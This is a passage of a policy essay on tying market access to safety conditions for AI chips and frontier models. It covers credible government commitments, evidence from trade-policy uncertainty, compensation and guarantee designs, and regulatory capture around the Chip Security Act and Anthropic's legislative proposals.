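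A simplified version with invented numbers, covering only safety, shows how. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding n points costs a company (n²/100) million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 20 points cost $4 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
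| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| The finished product needs 40 points | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| The developer must add 35, and the finished product needs 70 | 35 | 35 | 70 | $22.75 million | $22.75 million |

Without a rule, each company contributes 25 points and stops, because another point would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If only the second company has to reach 40 points, the developer can do nothing and still collect half the revenue from a 40-point product. The second company does more than before, but the product falls from 50 points to 40. With suitable rules for both, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without any rule.

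The rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that it requires no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, the developer would invest little in safety voluntarily, so a weak rule couldn't reduce that investment by much. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

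Promises of market access can backfire when they depend only on what customers do, because the supplier may then do less for safety itself. If the US government gave data centers easier access to chips in return for guarding and tracking them well, a chipmaker could leave more of the security to its customers. Requiring security features in the chip as well would be safer. The risk is probably greater for AI models, because leading developers already do a good deal of safety testing that they could cut back.

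In the model, a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in this way. This makes Europe's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems a little less worrying, because the duties for developers of general-purpose models stayed in force. If Europe had instead postponed those duties and kept the high-risk rules, the companies that adapt the models would have had to make up for whatever the developers stopped doing.

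## Whether companies can believe the promise

A chipmaker that is sure it will pass the government's test still has to guess whether the government will then open the market. Officials may sincerely promise access today and still have good reasons to break that promise once the chipmaker has spent its money.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have reason to break a promise even if it wants only what is best for the public and knows what its policies will do. One of the paper's examples is the patent. Before anyone has invented a product, the government does best to promise inventors a patent. Once the product exists, the public would be better off if anyone could make it, so the government then does best to refuse the patent, and inventors who expect this won't invent.

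Their other example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. It can announce that it will never build levees there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

In both cases officials treat past decisions as fixed, although people made those decisions by predicting what officials would do. Let x be how much companies invest and π the policy they expect later. Officials who decide afresh each time leave out this effect:

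(change in x when expected π changes) × (benefit to the public when x changes)

Companies decide how much to invest based on the policy they expect. But once they have invested, nothing makes officials count that influence when they choose the policy. Leaving it out makes no difference only if companies ignore future policy or their investment is worth nothing to the public. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem can arise even when officials weigh every future consequence of their choice.

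Suppose a chipmaker has spent $200 million on a tamper-proof module that works. The government could require the module on every exported chip and still keep its export limits. That may be the safest policy, since the module already exists and the company can't get its money back. But every other chipmaker would learn not to start a similar project.

Hold-up deters investment only if the government demands a large enough share of the market's value after the company has done the work. If the market is worth $1 billion to the company and officials demand 80 percent of that before opening it, the company should accept, because $200 million is better than nothing. But before starting, the company had only an 80 percent chance of passing the test, so such a deal was worth $160 million to it, less than the cost of the work. A company that expects this demand won't build the feature, and the government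 will get neither the feature nor the money. The danger is smaller for a feature that customers want anyway, such as software for monitoring chips, because the company can earn something from it without the government's permission.

### Three kinds of failure

The bargain can break down in three ways. The government can withhold or revoke access from a company that did what it asked, just as it can be tempted to withdraw patent protection once an invention exists. It can also grant access to companies that didn't comply, just as it can end up protecting houses built on a flood plain after saying it wouldn't. Or a company can stop complying once it has access, since it is just as tempted as the government to break its promise.

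| Case | Government withheld or revoked access | Noncompliant companies got access | Company stopped complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for rare childhood diseases | Partly (lapse) | | |
| FDA commissioner's vouchers | Disputed | | |
| Accelerated drug approval | | | Sometimes (late trials) |
| 1970s car standards | | Yes | |
| California's electric car mandate | Partly | Yes | |
| Volkswagen's diesels | | | Yes, outside the laboratory |
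| Cambodia's quota bonus | | Yes | |
| Europe's tariff preferences for Cambodia | Yes, for the factories | | Yes, by the government |
| Mexican factories under the USMCA | | | Alleged in about 40 cases |
| Key recovery | | Yes | Probably |
| Diffusion Rule | Yes | | |
| Nvidia's H20 | Yes | | |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Yes | | |
| Data centers on federal land | | Yes | |
| Europe's rules for high-risk AI | | Yes (postponed) | |

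The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, the six extra months for pediatric studies and the 2016 encryption rule avoided all three failures, and so has G42's deal, as far as outsiders can tell. The H200 case doesn't fit the table because Beijing was mostly responsible for keeping the chips out of China.

These cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that companies should fear leniency toward their rivals about as much as a broken promise of market access, because either can make the investment worthless.

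### The value of waiting

Doubt about the government's promise weakens the incentive more when a company can delay its decision. In the first section's example, access is worth $1 billion, the cost is $200 million and the chance of passing the test is 0.8. If p, the chance that the government keeps its promise, is 0.5, the company expects to gain $200 million by building now.

Now suppose an election next year will settle whether the promise stands, with even odds. If the company waits and the promise fails, it spends nothing. If the promise stands, it builds a year late and gains $600 million, or about $545 million after discounting at 10 percent. Waiting is therefore worth about $273 million on average, which is more than building now, even though that is profitable too.

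| What the company expects to find after a year | It builds now only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| The offer has expired | 0.25 |
| The offer stands, but access is worth a fifth less because rivals got there first | 0.50 |
| The offer stands unchanged | 0.79 |

A deadline would reduce the value of waiting, if companies believed the deadline. Rewarding whoever finishes first would also help.

The option to wait matters only when the company can't recover what it spends. In the trade models that Handley and Limão (2022) review in *Trade Policy Uncertainty*, a possible tariff increase discourages companies from starting to export, while a possible tariff cut doesn't encourage them, because they can wait and start after the cut. The company's decision depends on how likely a tariff increase is and how much it would reduce profit.

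### Evidence from Portugal and China

Before Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, its exporters already paid reduced tariffs in the Community and in Spain, but either could have withdrawn the reductions. Without them, tariffs would have averaged 8 percent in the Community and 14 percent in Spain. Joining made the low tariffs secure. *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (Handley and Limão, 2015) uses this change to study the effect of certainty separately from the effect of lower tariffs.

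They calculated how much profit exporters in each industry would have lost if the reductions had ended, and compared this with changes in the number of exporters and their sales between 1985 and 1987. Before Portugal joined, fewer companies exported in industries where the possible loss was larger, but this pattern disappeared afterwards. The strength of the pattern implied that companies had seen about a one-in-three chance of losing the reductions.

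The predicted effects of the whole reform accounted for 61 percent of the growth in the number of exporters and 87 percent of the growth in sales. With uncertainty held constant, tariff cuts produced only 20 percent of the predicted effect on the number of exporters and 30 percent of the predicted effect on sales. Much of the gain therefore came from making existing access secure.

China's case is larger and more contested. The United States gave China its ordinary tariff rates in 1980 but had to renew them every year. During the 1990s the House of Representatives voted three times to withdraw them. In 2000 Chinese goods faced an average tariff of 4 percent, which would have risen to 31 percent without renewal. China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 made the low rates permanent.

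Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, measured the threat to each product as the share of operating profit that its exporters would lose:

1 − (τ₁/τ₂)^σ

Here τ₁ is one plus the current tariff, τ₂ is one plus the threatened tariff, and σ measures how strongly buyers react to prices and is set at 3. At the average tariffs of 4% and 31%, 1 − (1.04/1.31)³ is about 0.5, so exporters stood to lose about half their profit.

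Chinese exports of the products most threatened by higher tariffs grew fastest between 2000 and 2005, but only in industries where companies couldn't recover the cost of starting to export. The result held after Handley and Limão accounted for changes in American demand for each product and in China's exports to other countries. They estimate that exporters had expected a 13 percent chance each year of losing the low tariffs, and that removing most of this risk explains about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States.

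Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, dispute the timing. The products facing the largest potential tariff increases in 2000 were also those whose tariffs had fallen most in 1980, and trade can take 20 years to complete 90 percent of its adjustment to a tariff cut. Some of the growth after 2001 could therefore be a late response to the 1980 cuts. Using data from 1974 on, they estimate that the chance of losing the low tariffs was 81 percent in 1981 and 5 to 10 percent by the late 1990s, and that it fell by less than two percentage points between 1999 and 2008. The published version, *Trade Policy Dynamics* (2025), dates the main improvement to 1986–92.

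This seriously challenges the claim that joining the WTO made the difference, but it doesn't weaken the case that certainty matters. In Alessandria and colleagues' model, exporters would have completed about 90 percent of the adjustment by 1985 if they had fully trusted the 1980 tariff cut, but because of their doubts they completed only about a third.

If Handley and Limão are right, a formal guarantee can change chipmakers' behavior within a few years. But if Alessandria and colleagues are right, companies learned to trust the United States mostly by watching it renew the tariffs year after year, and chipmakers have no such record to go on. I lean toward the second reading because it covers a much longer period. But even a long record can mislead. In *Trade War and Peace*, the same researchers find no rise in the expected risk of a trade war before 2018, when the United States began raising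 tariffs on Chinese goods.

Both studies concern companies that mostly knew how to make their product. Inventing a security feature adds the risk that the research fails, so a government can't use the estimates to predict how much research a firmer promise would lead to. The tariffs also weren't a reward for anything an exporter did. American business leaders opposed attaching any conditions to China's tariffs, and a toy company's chief executive told the Senate in 1996 that "Conditionality means uncertainty." A condition creates less uncertainty when a company can meet it by itself.

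### Ways to make the promise firmer

Congress could make the reward law by requiring BIS to exempt any chip that meets the condition. Under its general regulations, BIS can revoke an export license without notice, but changing a statute requires a vote of Congress. A statute could also bind other parts of the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule, so a chipmaker with a promise from BIS alone may not have one from the officials who make the decision. However, the government would lose the ability to respond to a new threat within days, and a later Congress could still repeal the law.

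A contract with damages leaves the government free to change the rules but requires it to compensate the company if it does. American courts have enforced promises of this kind. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them lenient accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had to pay damages. The weakness of such contracts is that a company may wait years for a judgment.

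Setting money aside in advance removes that delay and the risk that a later government refuses to pay. The vaccine donors did this, and it is the strongest protection discussed here against a broken promise. It is also the least flexible, because nobody can spend the money on anything else, and a badly written contract may require the government to pay for a useless product. For chips, the fund could be smaller and pay out only if the government withdrew access.

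A tradable reward, such as a priority review voucher, gives a company something it can sell before policy changes. This protects companies that have already earned the reward, but not those still doing the research when a program lapses. Trading also means the government no longer controls who uses the reward. That hardly matters for a faster drug review, but a chipmaker that sold its export permission to a rival whose chips lack security features would defeat the program's purpose. The government could restrict trading to makers of certified chips, but most of them would already have their own permission and so have little reason to buy more.

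With automatic certification, any chip that passes a published test gets access, and officials have no further say. This makes the promise of access considerably more credible to companies. But the government can no longer use its judgment about anything the test doesn't cover, and it must let in an imitation that passes, so automatic certification makes sense only for features with reliable tests.

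Staged access reduces how much money a company has to risk on the government's promise. If a $200 million project divides into four steps of $50 million, and each finished step opens another quarter of the market, the company never has more than $50 million of unrewarded work. The government has to open part of the market before it has the full feature, but it gives up little because it can stop after any step, and it keeps some leverage until the last one. Some features can't be divided this way, however, since a tamper-proof module that is three-quarters finished, for example, may protect nothing.

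Grandfathering lets products that met the old condition keep their access when the government tightens the rules. The government can then no longer remove a product that turns out to be weaker than it thought. It can limit this risk by protecting only a particular chip model, not the company's later ones, because customers soon want newer chips. The government therefore gives up less by grandfathering chips than by grandfathering factories or power stations that run for decades. But grandfathering does not help a company whose chip is still in development when the rules change, unless the government protects projects as well as products.

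### Keeping the power to revoke

Most of these devices work by limiting the government's freedom to change the rules, a limit that a security agency can rarely accept. The agency may need to respond if someone defeats the feature, a friendly country starts passing chips to a hostile one, or AI changes so that far fewer chips are enough to build something dangerous. BIS cited advances in cloud computing and AI infrastructure as its reason for the November 2026 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

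Policy can also reverse quickly, as it did over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Some threats are predictable enough to write into the promise. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers set out those responses in advance. For example, a certificate could end automatically if outside testers copied a chip's secret key or if more than 1 percent of certified chips went missing. The company would know these conditions and could work to avoid them. But nobody can list every threat that will matter in five years.

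For the rest, the government could keep its power to revoke and compensate companies that had kept their side of the bargain. In the example above, payment would go only to a company whose feature had passed the test:

| What the government pays if it revokes access | Company builds if p exceeds (offer expires) | Company builds now if p exceeds (it could wait a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.79 |
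| The $200 million cost of the feature | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| The $1 billion of lost profit | 0 | 0 |

Repaying the cost looks like the better choice because it removes most of the company's risk without preventing a necessary change. A government facing a serious threat would still be willing to pay $200 million to stop the exports, but it might hesitate if it owed $1 billion. Having to pay compensation also discourages a government from revoking access only to extract better terms.

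It does make the promise more expensive for taxpayers. At p = 0.5 the expected payment is $80 million, or 40 percent of what it would cost to fund the feature outright. Officials would also be tempted to say the feature had failed to avoid paying, and the evidence might be secret. An independent person with a security clearance would have to settle disputes.

The promise should also cover the case where the government lifts the restriction for everyone. The government hasn't revoked anything then, but a company that built the required feature has still lost its advantage. A promise to repay the cost of building the feature would have protected companies that built key recovery before the government stopped requiring it. Committing to keep the restriction for years would be worse, because the government would have to maintain a rule that no longer served a purpose.

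Time-limited guarantees require less of the government, and some evidence suggests they work. In 2014 the EU lengthened the period before it reviewed its tariff preferences for developing countries, and one study cited in Handley and Limão's 2022 review estimates that this raised exports under the scheme by about 7 percent. A guarantee can also be partial. WTO members promise not to raise tariffs above a ceiling but can change them freely below it, and several studies find that lower ceilings increase trade. BIS could similarly guarantee buyers of certified chips a minimum yearly quantity and allow more when it thought that was safe.

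How long a guarantee must last depends partly on how long the research takes. Suppose access brings in $150 million a year, and the company again spends $200 million at the start with a 0.8 chance of success. If it could start selling immediately, two years of guaranteed access would cover its cost at a 10 percent discount rate. If the research takes four years, the company would need three years of guaranteed access after that. The government would then have to keep a promise made in 2027 until the end of 2033, about seven years, whereas the broad US limits on AI chip exports to China were only four years old in late 2026.

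A time limit alone works for features that are quick to develop, such as location checks, but these probably don't need much of a reward. For a feature that takes four years to develop, the government would have to combine a guarantee with compensation, and preferably open some markets earlier to partial versions.

A firmer guarantee also gives the company less reason to keep complying, because it has less to lose by stopping. The guarantee should therefore protect the company from changes in policy but not from its own lapses. A chipmaker that stopped issuing security updates, or hid a successful attack on its chips, would lose its access and its claim to compensation.

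## Regulatory capture: who writes the condition and who gains from it

A firm promise and a reliable test do little good if the condition requires the wrong thing. The companies that want access often know the most about the technology and have the most money at stake, so they will try to influence what the condition requires. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies, or others with money at stake, shape rules for their own benefit. It can make a condition too weak to protect anyone, or strict in ways that mainly hurt competitors.

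### How companies profit from rules

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mostly serves them. An established company may prefer a barrier against newcomers to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who take a share of it. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Each traveler lost too little money to fight about it. Stigler's claim goes too far as a general rule, since Congress set the 1970 car standards against carmakers' wishes.

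*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In a hypothetical example, every chipmaker must spend $200 million designing a security feature. A company that sells 2 million chips pays $100 per chip, while a rival that sells 50,000 pays $4,000 per chip and leaves the market. If the larger company can then charge $150 more per chip without losing sales, it collects an extra $300 million and ends up $100 million ahead, whether or not the feature protects anyone.

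Such a company also benefits from having respectable allies. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) took its title from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which helped bootleggers by closing the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to vote for the law. A rule backed by such an alliance isn't necessarily bad, but sincere support from safety advocates doesn't show who will profit from it.

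### Why market access attracts lobbying

Market access can be worth so much that lobbying to weaken the test pays better than doing the research. In the earlier example, a company can build a real feature for $200 million or an imitation for $50 million. Access is worth $1 billion, and the government has an even chance of keeping its promise. If the real feature passes the test 90 percent of the time and the imitation 30 percent, the real one is worth an expected $250 million after costs and the imitation $100 million. If lobbying loosened the test so that the imitation passed 80 percent of the time, the imitation would be worth $350 million. The company could then spend anything less than $100 million on lobbying that was sure to work and still do better than by building the real feature.

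Officials often have a lot of discretion over who gets access, which gives companies a reason to please them in ways that have nothing to do with safety. Critics made this complaint about the FDA's national priority vouchers. Access also barely appears in the government's budget, whereas Congress has to vote the money for a grant program and opponents can point to the total. The Chip Security Act would affect exports worth billions of dollars, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost to the government at $12 million.

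*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists further conditions in AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and companies that know more than their regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, and the big technology companies that provide it have a stake in the rules they advise on.

### Who gains from the chip bills

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*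 (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass and intends to propose stricter rules next year, so this isn't neutral testimony. Both statements could also be honest, since the association speaks for many companies and some may find tracking harder than Nvidia does. The bill also allowed inspections and company attestations as well as location pings, so "we can do this" may not have referred to the hardest option. But Nvidia had already announced software that could estimate a chip's location, and two weeks after Foster's interview it said overseas neoclouds would have to use its tool. These announcements make Foster's account fairly believable, at least for simple location checks.

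Salop and Scheffman's theory suggests that Nvidia might have supported the bill if it could meet the requirement more easily than its rivals. But Nvidia evidently expected to lose more than it would gain. Customers might distrust tracked chips, and Nvidia also earns revenue from chips that are later smuggled. At $25,000 each, the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 would have been worth $3.5 billion. This doesn't show that Nvidia wanted the smuggling, and when chips were scarce it could have sold the same chips to other buyers.

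Even if the association exaggerated the difficulty, that would show only an attempt to influence Congress. Capture also requires Congress to give way for the companies' benefit. The bill did become looser between May 2025 and June 2026, as one would expect if there were capture. But there were good reasons for some of the changes, such as allowing inspections for data centers that keep their chips offline.

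Companies that sell location technology are on the other side. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and expects location verification to be the main way of complying. GeoComply says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. The paper also carries the name of the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that campaigns for American technological superiority, so it resembles Yandle's alliance quite closely. The system it describes needs a network of servers run by "trusted entities", and a company the government trusted to run them could earn money from the work for years.

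GeoComply's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but not to reject them. Its technical argument for timing a chip's replies rests on basic physics. But its prediction that exporters will mostly choose location verification deserves more suspicion, because inspections or attestations may be cheaper and would earn GeoComply less.

Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 is clearer evidence of influence. That bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Business Times reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed from the annual defense bill. However, the White House had its own reasons to want flexibility over chip sales, so it is hard to know how much difference Nvidia's lobbying made. The bill also had little to do with safety. American cloud companies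 would have had first access to scarce chips, and Microsoft publicly supported the bill, so a large company stood to benefit whichever side won.

A year later the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills were in the House's final version of the defense bill, despite Nvidia's long opposition to tighter controls. Lawmakers had become angrier after questioning Jensen Huang about smuggling and about his relationship with a woman who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. Nvidia's influence has limits, but by then the bill no longer forced the Commerce Department to require the harder security features, so the companies could keep much of what they wanted even if they lost the vote.

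### How AI companies influence policy

For AI developers, the most direct evidence comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy and what capture would look like. The experts mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
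| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel and don't measure how well it works. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about strict rules that shut out small companies.

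Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He worries more that the many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could pressure a central AI regulator. A doctors' association might, for example, ask for a safety condition on medical AI that no product could meet. So a government can't prevent capture just by excluding AI companies from writing the conditions.

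### The dispute over Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law on the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how quickly AI can help build better AI, and government control over the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block a model's training or release. Selling an advanced model would therefore depend on meeting safety conditions.

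David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be ruinous for the many small, specialized models that businesses use. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

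The strength of this argument depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose audits and evaluators cost a company $20 million a year (an invented figure). Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV*, reports that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August. It would spend about 0.03 percent of that on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. But if the law covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in Illinois do, no company would have to spend more than 4 percent of its revenue.

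Amodei had answered the charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. If the new law did the same, Sacks's objection would be much weaker. But exemptions also reduce safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

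Two other parts of Amodei's plan fit poorly with an attempt at capture. He thinks states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted lenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and approval, which makes more sense for catastrophes that would cost more than any company could pay.

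Anthropic could still be acting in its own interest. In the Chicago model of the AI race, all the companies can be better off if they all slow down. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the model's creators, says companies may support regulation because shared limits reduce the pressure to cut safety. A company with this motive gains from the rule, but so does the public, whereas the chipmaker in the earlier example gained only by driving out a rival.

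Anthropic's own behavior fits this explanation. Häggström (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is at most a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. One would expect roughly this promise from a company that fears losing ground if it waits alone, but also from one that wants credit for caution without giving up much, so the promise can't settle which motive Anthropic has.

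In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) discussed Amodei's September essay, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A common speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage, but if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, followers could catch up while the leader waited.

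A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices looks more like capture than the November plan does. Politico published it in October:

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | The government can block training or release |
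| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | States can go further in most areas |
| Outside evaluators | Companies may pay them, and they can certify themselves | They work inside the company with access like an employee's |

The figures in the first row come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also have overridden state laws, only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

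Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices wanted to see the company's ideas in bill form and that the draft left out some of what the company would like in a law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino also admitted that the language on state laws was too imprecise. In December Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Anthropic also had an understandable reason to limit the government's power after its fight with the Pentagon. Still, the draft would have given the company weak rules and protection from stronger ones. That outcome is much closer to what the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared than to Sacks's complaint.

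### Making capture harder

Published criteria make favoritism easier to spot, because a company that officials reject can show that it met them. But publishing the criteria doesn't help if companies have already shaped them. The agency should therefore publish a draft, along with the comments it receives, before the rule takes effect. In November 2026, BIS put its chip rule into force before asking for comments.

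Independent testing helps only if the tester doesn't need to please the company. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for a better arrangement. It reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A government would also find far fewer people qualified to audit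 an advanced AI model than to measure factory pollution.

Open standards stop one supplier from controlling how everyone complies. Before adopting a location verification method, BIS could require anyone with a relevant patent to disclose it and license it cheaply. California could have avoided much of the trouble with Unocal's gasoline patent this way.

Allowing several ways to comply also reduces a single supplier's power, but companies will tend to choose the easiest. If a chipmaker can either build location checks or sign a statement that its chips are where they should be, it will probably sign. The agency should require every method to meet the same standard, such as detecting a set share of test smuggling attempts.

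Small companies need help with fixed costs, but exempting them from the condition can defeat its purpose. If a small chipmaker were exempt, for example, smugglers would buy its chips. Paying for a small company's tests is safer, and it could be cheap compared with losing a competitor. The agency could also run a shared testing laboratory. Neither measure would cover the cost of designing the required feature, so some small companies would still stay out.

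Expiry dates force lawmakers to review a rule that may no longer serve its purpose. They also weaken the promise of market access that companies rely on when they invest, and each renewal gives those who benefit from the rule another chance to lobby. The test could expire every few years, while companies that had already passed it kept their access for a fixed period. Officials could then replace a weak test without breaking their promise to those companies.

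Disclosure would have helped most in the dispute over chip tracking. American lobbyists must report how much they spend and which bills they work on, but not what they tell lawmakers about whether a requirement is feasible. Congress could ask companies for signed, public answers to technical questions, with trade secrets removed. In that dispute, Nvidia would have had to support or contradict its trade group's doubts.

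Officials would still need to know whether the answers were true. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government, and the Chip Security Act would pay for about ten more employees at BIS. Even a small team with its own chips could test a tracking method, so BIS wouldn't have to choose between the claims of a chipmakers' trade group and those of a company selling the technology.
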